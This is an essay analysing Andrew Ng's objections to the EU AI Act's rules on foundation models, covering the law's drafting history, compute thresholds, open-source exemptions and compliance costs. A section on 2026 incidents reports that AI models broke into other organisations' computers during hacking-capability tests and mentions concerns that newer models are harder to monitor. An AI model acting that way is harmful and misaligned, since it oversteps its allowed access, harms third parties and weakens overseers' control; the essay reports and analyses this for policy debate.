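# Andrew Ng's critique of the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models and general-purpose AI

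## The disputed rules and what Ng said about them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament adopted it in 2024. Most of its rules concern particular uses of AI, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications. But late in the negotiations, the law nearly failed over whether it should also put duties on the companies that train foundation models. These are large models, like the one behind ChatGPT, that are trained on broad data and that other firms can adapt to many tasks.

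Andrew Ng is a machine-learning researcher who led Google Brain and then AI work at the Chinese company Baidu. He founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI and invests in AI start-ups through AI Fund, which Fortune (2018) described as an incubator. In late 2023 he argued that governments should regulate applications, meaning software built for a particular purpose, and not the underlying technology.

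### How model rules entered the Act

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use. Developers of systems for riskier uses, such as law enforcement, would have to assess and reduce the risks, as TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* recounts. A model with no fixed purpose had no obvious place in that scheme. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, date the first calls to fill the gap to August 2021. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, instead drafted an article that left general-purpose AI outside the rules until somebody put it to a regulated use. That person, not the original developer, would then take on the duties. Ng asked for something similar two years later.

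France proposed the first duties on general-purpose AI. On 13 May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, the French presidency circulated a replacement for the Slovenian article in the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). It covered any general-purpose system that others might use for a high-risk purpose. The developer would have to meet many of the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and technical documentation, and help downstream firms (those that build products on the system) meet theirs. A developer could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions, provided it did so in good faith. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt. The duties applied whether or not the system was open source.

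That date was disputed after the final deal, when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that the negotiators had added the foundation-model rules late. In *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent supporter of the rules, pointed to the French text of May 2022, and he had the date right. LeCun's complaint better fits the two tiers in the final law, which took shape only in the autumn of 2023.

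The Czech presidency, which followed the French, wanted general-purpose systems with high-risk uses to meet every duty for high-risk systems. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament went further. On 14 June 2023 it approved its own version of the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to AIhub's *European parliament approves draft EU AI act* (2023). This version introduced the term "foundation model". A new Article 28b put duties on the developers of all such models, regardless of how the models were later used. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document the model for downstream firms and register it in an EU database.

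Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which they settle a law's final wording. After a session on 24 October 2023, they seemed close to a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, presented a draft on 5 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the draft would require every developer to supply technical documentation and proof of compliance with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and submit to audits. The negotiators had not agreed on the criteria for identifying the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to set them within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself.

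The talks broke down on 10 November. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that several large member states, including France and Germany, asked at a technical meeting for the whole approach to foundation models to be withdrawn, and that Parliament's representatives walked out. France, which had written the first duties on general-purpose AI, was now leading the opposition to them. Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had been lobbying against model rules, and both governments hoped they would grow into rivals of the American firms.

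### The French, German and Italian paper

On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They supported the Act as a whole, but argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI systems and not in the technology. The law could therefore cover general-purpose systems that are available for specific applications, in their view, but should leave out foundation models.

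They proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation for the models. Each developer would publish a model card, a data sheet with details such as the number of parameters, the intended use and known limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could introduce them after a period of observation and an impact assessment. The model card was the only mandatory element, and a developer who ignored it might have faced no penalty beyond publicity for some years.

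The three governments also rejected the two tiers. According to the Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), they feared that customers would trust smaller European developers less if those developers faced lighter rules. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology if it wanted to compete at the top level.

Parliament refused to accept this. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Axel Voss, a German member, who wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would need to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, and that Parliament was asking for exactly these. If Voss was right, the two sides disagreed less about what developers should disclose than about whether anyone could punish them for not disclosing it.

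On 19 November, the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers, weakened the duties, and replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the final law. By 6 December the working draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), also contained an exemption for open-source models. The last trilogue began that day and ended in a deal on 8 December, after a long session in which police use of AI was as hard to settle as the rules for models. Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 (Lin, 2024, *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation*).

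### The two tiers of the adopted law

The lower tier covers all general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Their developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream firms the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. The upper tier covers GPAI models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. Developers of these models, open-source or not, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intrusion. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, goes through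 the requirements one by one and reports that most are disclosures to governments or downstream firms, and that only the training-data summary has to be public.

### Ng's statements, October 2023 to January 2024

Ng mentioned the Act in only two of his four main statements from that winter, and he criticised its duties on model developers in only one.

The first was a post on X on 31 October 2023 about a US executive order. President Biden had just signed the order, which required developers of very large models to run safety tests and report the results to the government. Ng (2023) wrote that laws are needed to make AI applications safe, fair and transparent. But he objected that the White House was treating AI as a security matter by relying on the Defense Production Act, a statute usually reserved for wars and emergencies. Ng is not known to have named the EU Act in any post on X.

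Ng mentioned the EU's law in *What Lawmakers Need to Know About AI*, an undated letter in The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's weekly newsletter. He must have written it before his Senate statement of December 2023, which cites it. He noted that the EU was about to pass a comprehensive law and said that he too favoured regulation. His complaint was about lawmakers in general, as he worried that few regulators understood AI well enough to write good rules.

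Ng's main statement on the Act is his letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), published in The Batch in mid-November. He wrote that France and Germany had derailed the Act "with good reason", because its provisions would burden companies that build foundation models. He credited the distinction between technology and applications to both LeCun and himself. In his examples, a foundation model is technology, while a website that uses it to offer a chat service or a medical device that uses it to talk to patients is an application. He objected that the Act would impose "onerous reporting requirements" on the model's developers, including those who mean to release open-source code. He also wrote that the EU worried needlessly about human extinction.

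Ng wrote the letter before the three governments circulated their paper on 18 November, so he was supporting the objection that France and Germany had raised in the talks, not the remedy they later proposed. That remedy included a model card for every foundation model, and Ng did not say in the letter whether he would accept even that much reporting. He was also writing about a draft, before the negotiators had agreed on the open-source exemption or lightened the duties.

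In the same letter, Ng praised a good part of the Act, saying it dealt thoughtfully with a number of applications, including systems that sort job applications and systems that predict crime. He approved of how the Act assesses the risks of these systems and requires developers to reduce them. The final law kept rules on both. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. On crime prediction, the final law is stricter than Ng's description, since it bans some forms, with effect from February 2025. Lawmakers have since added a ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which takes effect in December 2026.

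On 24 November the Indian newspaper Mint published *Seeing more bad AI regulation than good* (D'Monte, 2023), an interview in which Ng again said that AI needs good regulation but that he was seeing more of the bad kind around the world. He preferred the approach of India and other Asian countries.

In early December, in the week of the last trilogue, Ng spoke at a closed forum of the US Senate. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* mentions the EU Act once in several pages. He observed that the Act tries to take a tiered approach to risk, but said this works only if lawmakers identify what is actually risky. He proposed judging risk by the nature of the application, since a medical device can kill while a chat service can misinform, and by reach. A company whose chatbot talks to 100 million people poses far more risk than a research project with 100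 test users, and it can also better afford to comply. Ng therefore did not object to tiers themselves, or to compulsory transparency, which he wanted Congress to impose on the largest platforms. He objected to ranking models by training compute, which he compared to regulating electric motors by horsepower. His stated target was the White House order. The criticism applies equally to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but Ng did not make that connection in the statement.

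The sharpest comment on the finished deal, often easy to mistake for Ng's, appeared in *Europe Clamps Down*, an unsigned news article that The Batch published in mid-December. In the closing passage, headed "We're thinking", which gives the newsletter's opinion, the editors wrote that the EU restricts some applications in helpful ways but limits foundational technology in ways they expected to "hurt innovation in EU member states". They welcomed the late changes in favour of small companies and open-source developers. Ng founded the company that publishes the newsletter, and the passage closely follows his distinction between applications and technology, so he very probably agreed. But he signed only the letter at the top of that issue, *Google’s Answer to GPT-4, Europe's Restrictions on AI, Open Source’s New Champion*, and the letter is about the Senate forum and does not mention the EU.

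His January letter from Davos, *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum* (2024), written after the deal, doesn't either. Ng reported that conversations about regulation had become much more sensible over the previous six months, but warned that large companies were still pressing for testing, reporting and perhaps licensing requirements on open-source software. Part of that description would fit the Act, though he may have had American proposals in mind.

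### Whom the supporters of the rules were answering

Supporters of rules for foundation models published several replies in November and December 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, addressed the German, French and Italian proposal in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It presumed that the three governments meant to shield Aleph Alpha and Mistral, and it disputed the argument that no other product is regulated at the level of the model. Marcus's *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* quotes at length from another letter, which argued that a flaw in one foundation model can spread to thousands of applications whose builders cannot fix it.

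These are replies to a position Ng shared with LeCun, the three governments and Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TIME that any regulation should target applications, not infrastructure. None of the supporters' letters found so far mentions Ng, and he is not known to have answered any of them. Marcus did reply directly to LeCun in a dispute over when the model rules began, but Ng had no part in it.

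## Whether the law should cover models or only their uses

Ng's case against duties on model developers comes down to four claims, though he never set them out as a list:

1. A foundation model is a general technology with no purpose of its own, like an electric motor.
2. It does harm only when somebody puts it to a particular use.
3. Lawmakers can judge those uses one by one and write rules for each.
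4. Duties on the model itself therefore add cost without adding safety.

*Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, written for the Senate forum, uses electric motors to distinguish technologies from applications. Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor was a technology, while a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. Nobody can list everything a motor might do, but a regulator can examine a blender and identify what could go wrong with it. Ng also counted as technology any system in a company's data centre that engineers test but end users cannot reach, and called it "essentially a piece of math".

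Arthur Mensch of Mistral made the same argument by comparing foundation models to a programming language. In November 2023 he said that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate the language (quoted in Willison, 2023). He described foundation models as a more abstract way of programming computers than C, and saw nothing in their behaviour that called for different rules.

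That last step is doubtful, because a person has to know how malware works to write it in C, but may not need to know this to get it from a model. The Future of Life Institute made this point in its reply to the three governments, arguing that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens. It also rejected a comparison with hammers, because no hammer design can stop someone from hitting a person with it. It noted that gun-rights advocates make a similar argument, but that restrictions on how a technology is made and sold can reduce the damage it does, no matter who ends up with it.

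The gun comparison proves little because a gun, unlike a model, has a narrow purpose. The institute made a better point, that OpenAI and others charge for access to their models, so the models are already products. Ng's examples include the data centre and the medical device but omit the stage in between, when a developer sells general access to thousands of firms. At that stage the model has customers but still no particular purpose, and his two categories leave unclear who should be responsible for it.

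### Who can repair a medical chatbot

The most direct reply to the claim that rules for each use are enough was an open letter to the German government in November 2023. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Marcus, who quotes it at length. They wrote that only the developer knows a model's training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weak points, and that if the developer does not deal with severe risks in the model, "they won't be mitigated at all".

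Ng's example of a medical product is a good test of this. Suppose a supplier sells a hospital a chatbot for patients who have just gone home, and the chatbot runs on a model rented from another company. A patient asks how much of a painkiller to take, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Several faults could be responsible.

| Fault | What the hospital's supplier can do | What the model's developer can do |
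|---|---|---|
| The dosing guide that the chatbot consults is out of date | Find the error and replace the guide | Nothing; the guide belongs to the supplier |
| The chatbot does not ask about age, kidney disease or other medicines | Rewrite its instructions | Nothing; the supplier wrote the instructions |
| No rule passes risky questions to a nurse | Add one | Nothing; the supplier designs the service |
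| The model learned false doses from its training text | Catch some errors in testing and check answers against a table, but not correct the model | Look for the bad text and retrain |
| The training data cover some groups of patients poorly | Notice worse answers if it tests for each group, but not inspect the data | Examine the data and add to them |
| Certain wordings get past the model's safeguards | Block the wordings it knows about | Strengthen the safeguards for every customer at once |
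| An update changes the model's answers after the hospital has approved the chatbot | Test again, if it learns of the update | Give warning and keep the old version available |

A regulator of medical devices could deal with the faults in the guide, the instructions and the hand-off to a nurse without speaking to the model's developer, so Ng's approach handles them well. The other faults are harder, but the letter overstated its case even on those. A supplier that has to use a poor model can have ordinary software calculate the doses, or bar the chatbot from answering questions about them. If the model is open-weight, the supplier can also retrain it to some extent. The Future of Life Institute conceded that application developers can reduce factual mistakes, and claimed only that a more accurate model would make every product built on it more reliable. It made a stronger claim about bias,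 arguing that skewed training data will increase discriminatory outputs whatever the product's developer does.

The letter is most convincing about faults that the supplier has no reason to look for. The supplier can run tests using the questions it expects patients to ask, but it cannot know which safeguards failed in the developer's own tests unless the developer tells it.

Someone who shares Ng's view could answer that the law need not impose any requirements on the developer. If a regulator refuses to approve a medical chatbot without evidence about the underlying model, companies that sell such chatbots will demand that evidence, and developers who want medical customers will provide it. The Commission's first draft relied on a similar mechanism. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December 2023 deal, the Commission expected firms that built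 high-risk systems to get the information they needed from their own suppliers. It was thinking mostly of narrow models trained for a single task, such as classifying images.

Whether this works with foundation models depends on bargaining power. The Future of Life Institute doubted that a small firm could obtain much from a large developer whose model it had to use. Neither side produced evidence from real contracts. But the example still counts against Ng's blanket objection to reporting requirements, because the maker of the medical device, whom he wants to regulate, needs some information from the model's developer to do its job properly. The Act's lower tier requires most developers to supply that information.

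### Horsepower and the 10^25 threshold

Ng also objected to using size to decide which models are risky. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor, suitable for an electric car, can do more damage than a 2-horsepower motor from a powerful blender. But he wrote that either one can go into a dangerous medical device, a bioweapons laboratory or an armed drone. Governments therefore regulate devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors. Similarly, both small and large models can give bad medical advice or generate disinformation.

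The Act's upper tier starts at 10^25 operations of training compute. For an ordinary language model, there is a simple rule for estimating the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. Training takes about two operations per parameter per token to run the text through the model, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

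- A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. It falls below the threshold.
- A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

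The figure roughly measures how much work went into a model, and more work has generally produced more capable models, but it does not show that anything changes at 10^25. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. It adds that smaller models with more and better training data could already outperform larger ones, so any fixed threshold would lose its meaning over time. The figure also does not measure a model's safeguards, the tools it can operate or who has access to it. In one respect, training compute is a weaker measure than the horsepower Ng compares it to, because horsepower measures what a motor can do, while training compute measures only what went into making the model.

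Ng was right that compute does not measure danger, but the Act uses it to decide which developers must look for danger. Exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the Commission can change the threshold or add models below it on other grounds. These provisions make a crude number easier to defend, but it will still cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) counted about 33 models above the threshold in July 2025, whereas the experts who drafted the EU's guidance had expected the upper tier to cover 5 to 15 developers. The figures are not directly comparable because one developer can own several models, but Soder and Prović considered the gap notable.

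In an email that Marcus paraphrases, Bengio called the numerical criterion imperfect and wanted lawmakers to refine it over time, but he thought a compromise with some criterion was far better than leaving foundation models uncovered. That is a sensible answer to someone who wants a better threshold, but it does not address Ng's argument that the law should leave foundation models uncovered.

Ng's alternative is to scale duties by a product's reach as well as its purpose. The idea comes from workplace safety, where the American regulator OSHA demands more of large employers than of small ones. It is attractive because users are easier to count than risks, and a start-up's duties would grow only as its business did. The EU partly agreed. Under the December 2023 text, the Commission could consider a model's reach when deciding whether to place the model in the upper tier, and would presume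 a large reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access.

But a model has no reach before its release, and some harms need only one user, as in two of Ng's own examples, the bioweapons laboratory and the armed drone. He would presumably leave these to the laws on weapons and biological products, which apply regardless of the number of users but depend on somebody noticing the laboratory or the drone.

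### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

When Ng objected in *Keep Open Source Free!* to the reporting requirements, nobody knew exactly what they would be. The Code of Practice filled in much of the detail in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and developers may comply with the Act in other ways, but Soder and Prović expected most to find the Code more practical. Thirteen scientists led the drafting over eleven months, with comments from more than 1,000 participants.

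In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties of the Act's lower tier, and the chapter on safety and security covers those of the upper tier. According to Soder and Prović, the safety chapter has a developer write down in advance what level of risk it would find unacceptable. The developer then tests the model at set points during development, partly by having people attack it to find weaknesses, and compares the results with those limits. Depending on the outcome, it releases the model, adds safeguards or stops development. It must also protect unreleased models from theft, name the people responsible for risk and send the EU's AI Office a report around the time of release. It must sometimes bring in outside evaluators.

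There are also deadlines for reporting incidents. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a July 2025 article in The Batch, lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death caused by a model.

The article's unsigned closing opinion applied Ng's motor analogy to the Code. The editors wrote that limiting the inherent risk of motors "would result only in relatively useless motors". They wanted the EU to ease the burden on developers of foundation models and address the practical risks of particular applications rather than the theoretical risks of the technology.

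Most of the Code does not fit this description. Testing models, securing them and reporting accidents do not make them less capable. The objection applies better to the rule that a developer may have to add safeguards or stop, because safeguards can block harmless requests along with harmful ones. Even so, the developer sets its own limits, within what the AI Office will accept. The word "theoretical" was reasonable in July 2025 but not a year later.

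### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI (2026) traced the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to an internal test of hacking ability. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three more break-ins, the earliest from April, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). These involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

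All four break-ins happened during tests, not while customers were using a product. Some of the models had commercial names, but two were research models that the companies had no plans to release. In Ng's terms, the systems were technology, because no one had yet built an application for the purpose at hand, but they still did harm. Rules for medical devices, recruitment software or chat services would not have applied. A rule based on reach would have ranked the tests near the bottom, alongside the research project with 100 test users that Ng gave as his example of low risk.

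There are two ways to defend a law that covers only uses. Mensch's is to punish the break-in and ignore the tool. Laws against hacking already exist, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's, in a case OpenAI calls meritless. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed the activity until the company told them. The other defence is to call a hacking test a use and regulate that. This is consistent, but it would place the duty on a model's developer before any product existed, which is very close to what Ng opposed.

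The incidents do not clearly support the Act either. Its duties on developers had applied since August 2025 and did not prevent the break-ins. But the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, after all four break-ins had happened, so the incidents show only how the rules worked without penalties. The harm also arose in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which the Act itself requires for the most powerful models, and this is awkward for supporters of the rules. Anthropic explained that such testing comes before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". That uncertainty is an equally good reason to check that the test environment has no connection to the internet.

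The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict or recall a model in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests to more than 30 developers by the end of August. In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the break-ins, after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

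The Commission asked more questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises them from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Only the developers could answer most of this, much as the letter to the German government had argued three years earlier. Under a law covering only uses, there would have been no downstream firm for the Commission to ask.

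It is unclear whether the Commission can do more than ask. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny recounts that a Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption. On that reading, the Commission will not police tests themselves, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI's prototype looks like the hardest case for this reading, since OpenAI never intended to put it on any market.

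The Commission could also treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. People familiar with the matter suggested this to Bloomberg, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). This approach would fit the Code, under which developers should assess risks during development as well as at release. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, but in early December the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

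## What the rules cost open source and small developers

Ng also complained that the model rules would impose "onerous reporting requirements", even on open-source developers. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, he argued that countries outside the US will fall further behind if regulation stifles open source, because so much of the talent and technology is American. He was writing there about regulation in general, not the EU's in particular. He gave no figures for either claim and did not say which requirements he found onerous or which draft he had in mind.

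### Parliament's draft and the open-source developers

The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 was the most demanding. Its Article 28b listed seven main duties for every foundation model, and only two, documentation and registration, were really about reporting. The rest told developers how to build and manage the model, so Ng's phrase understated what Parliament wanted. For example, developers had to examine their training data for bias, limit energy use, and run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for making sure that they complied.

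Article 28b explicitly covered models released under open-source licences. Parliament wrote an exemption for open-source AI components, but its last sentence excluded foundation models. Open Future, a think tank that supports open access, pointed out in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) that the text also contradicted itself. Under one of its explanatory recitals, posting open-source components in a public repository does not count as placing them on the market, so a volunteer group that posted a model online could not tell whether Article 28b applied to it. Open Future also counted six uses of the word "appropriate" in Article 28b, so even a willing developer would have struggled to know when it had done enough.

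Open-source developers objected before Ng did. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training datasets and models, wrote *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* while Parliament was still drafting. The letter warned that treating every foundation model as high-risk could make open-source research in Europe difficult or impossible and drive investment abroad, which is close to Ng's second claim. But LAION supported AI regulation and accepted rules for foundation models if they were proportionate to the risk. It also asked the EU to build public supercomputers, which might have helped small developers more than any exemption.

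*Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a paper signed by six organizations including EleutherAI, GitHub and Hugging Face, examines each duty in Article 28b. EleutherAI had released language models as a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and several of the paper's objections reflect that experience.

| Duty in Parliament's draft | The coalition's answer |
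|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, for example with independent experts | Acceptable, unless it means paying outside auditors |
| Examine the training data for suitability and bias | Acceptable |
| Write documentation and instructions for downstream firms | Acceptable |
| For generative models, guard against illegal output and summarise copyrighted training material | Acceptable |
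| Ensure and test performance, safety and cybersecurity | Only for commercial models or those above some threshold |
| Measure and limit energy use | Same limit; volunteers often train on other people's computers and cannot measure consumption |
| Run a quality management system | Same limit; "the biggest obstacle", because it needs a definite product and staff who know the law |
| Register the model in an EU database | Same limit |
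| Keep the documentation for ten years | Same limit; an informal group may have nobody to do it |

The coalition objected to duties that only an established company could carry out. It did not object to documentation, the main reporting duty, and wrote that every successful open-source project needs detailed documentation anyway to bring in new contributors and instruct users. It also wanted the law to confirm that posting a model in a repository triggers no duties, so the answers in the table apply only to models that somebody puts on the market or into service. The coalition was asking for amendments, whereas Ng wanted the technology left unregulated.

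### Who would pay, and how much

Supporters of the rules replied that few developers would bear the heavy duties. The open letter for a tiered approach, which Marcus quotes, argued that high-impact models cost so much to train that the rules would cover "fewer than 20 regulated entities in the world", each capitalised at more than $100 million. Thousands of European firms would build on their models and benefit from the rules.

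This is a good answer for the upper tier, but it does not address the duties on other developers. The coalition estimated that several hundred open models met Parliament's definition of a foundation model. If Ng was objecting to Parliament's draft, the small number of large developers was irrelevant, because that draft had no tiers.

Small firms were divided between those that build on other companies' models and those that train their own. Most are in the first group, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, spoke mainly for them. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, it explained that such firms cannot afford to train the models they depend on. Just before the last trilogue, in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, it argued that if the law spared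 the dominant developers, they would push compliance work onto their customers. It wanted outside bodies to assess those developers' models, but it welcomed lighter treatment for start-ups and medium-sized firms that train their own models.

The Alliance's president, Oliver Grün, started from Ng's principle. He said that "we should only regulate applications on a risk basis", but made an exception for models that dominate the market. The Alliance proposed to measure dominance by computing power, end users and business users. The last two measure reach, a criterion Ng had recommended to the US Senate for applications.

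The Alliance's argument points to a cost that Ng's letter omits. If a model's developer does not check it for a fault, every firm that builds on the model may have to. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) argued that the duty should fall on whoever can fix the problem most cheaply, and that fixing it once in the model is better than fixing it a thousand times in products. As the medical chatbot example showed, this works only for faults in the model itself.

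Stanford CRFM challenged developers to say which items were especially onerous if they considered the rules expensive. It also drew up a transparency report based on Parliament's disclosure requirements and assessed how much extra work each item would mean for a developer that already followed common practice. It rated 13 of the 16 items "minimal cost", including the model's size, the computing power used and the permitted uses. It rated the other three "some cost": the data sources, the summary of the data, and the account of risks and what the developer had done about them.

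These ratings are informal judgements rather than monetary estimates, and they leave out legal staff. That omission matters most for disclosing data sources, since the researchers noted that lawyers might have to review a disclosure that could expose the developer to liability. They did not feel able to estimate the cost of their upper tier, though they expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such a model. They also designed the proposal for commercial and well-resourced developers, and wanted exemptions for students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups. The exercise makes it hard to believe that disclosure alone would cripple a funded company like Mistral, but it does not show how disclosure would affect volunteers.

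The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b. The think tank, which wanted stricter rules, assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. It put the total at about €824,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Act's later threshold. That was 1.34% of the investment, compared with 0.07% for a model trained with 10^26 operations.

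This estimate has two weaknesses. First, the €360,000 for documentation and quality management comes from a Commission study of high-risk systems, which face different rules, so it should not be applied to models. Without it, the cost at 10^24 operations is about €464,000, or 0.8% of the investment. Second, the percentages are low largely because the budgets are so large. The cheapest model in the analysis requires €61 million, including €41 million for a year's salaries based on OpenAI's spending.

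The analysis covers only models trained with at least 10^24 operations, and is based on the assumption that internal evaluation takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in training compute. If that also holds for smaller models, internal evaluation would still cost about €270,000 for one trained with 10^23 operations. A well-funded start-up could pay that, but a group like the early EleutherAI probably could not. Ng therefore had a good case that Parliament's draft would overburden volunteers, but his case was weak for companies.

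### What an open-source developer must do under the adopted law

The final law dropped most of the duties that had worried the coalition, at least for models in the lower tier. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text, which a developer can use to work out in five steps which duties apply to it.

1. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. A model with public weights but a licence that forbids redistribution is only open-weight and does not qualify.
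2. The developer must publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information about its architecture and use.
3. If the model meets both conditions, the developer need not write the technical documentation for the authorities, which covers training, testing and evaluation results. It also need not prepare the information that other developers owe to downstream firms.
4. The developer must still adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.
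5. If the model poses systemic risk, the exemption ends and the developer must meet the duties of both tiers.

The fourth step exists because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data behind them or whether the developer respected copyright, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains. On systemic risk, the recital states only that openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse a developer from the rules. The reason is probably that publishing a dangerous model's weights lets outsiders remove its safeguards as well as study it.

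For a qualifying model in the lower tier, the rules require less than the coalition had offered to accept. The developer does not have to assess risks, examine the data for bias or write instructions for downstream firms. The copyright policy goes beyond the coalition's offer, but it builds on an opt-out that has been in EU copyright law since 2019. The training-data summary should be easy for a developer that already documents its data, as EleutherAI did with The Pile, its 800-gigabyte collection of training text. The smaller open-source developers Ng wanted to protect are therefore exempt from most of the reporting he complained about.

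Exempting a model shifts part of the cost to companies that build on it. A company that builds a medical chatbot on an exempt model, for example, has no right under Article 53 to documentation from the model's developer. It can examine the weights and run any test it likes, which customers of a closed model cannot do, but it must pay for the work itself.

In *Europe Clamps Down*, The Batch's editors credited the late exemption for open source to the "many people who pushed to protect innovation and openness". They made the exemption sound broader than it became, reporting that open-source developers would not have to disclose their training data. The adopted law requires all providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of that data.

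Hacker thought the exemption went too far. Two days after the deal, he called even the general duties for the lower tier "toothless" and wanted security measures, safeguards against illegal content and adversarial testing for all foundation models. He wanted minimum standards for open-source models trained with 10^24 operations or more. For capable models trained with around 10^23, he recommended banning open release and allowing access only through the developer's servers, because users can easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

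He was right about the safeguards, but the ban would have covered even small models. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. A ban at that level would have harmed open source roughly as Ng feared.

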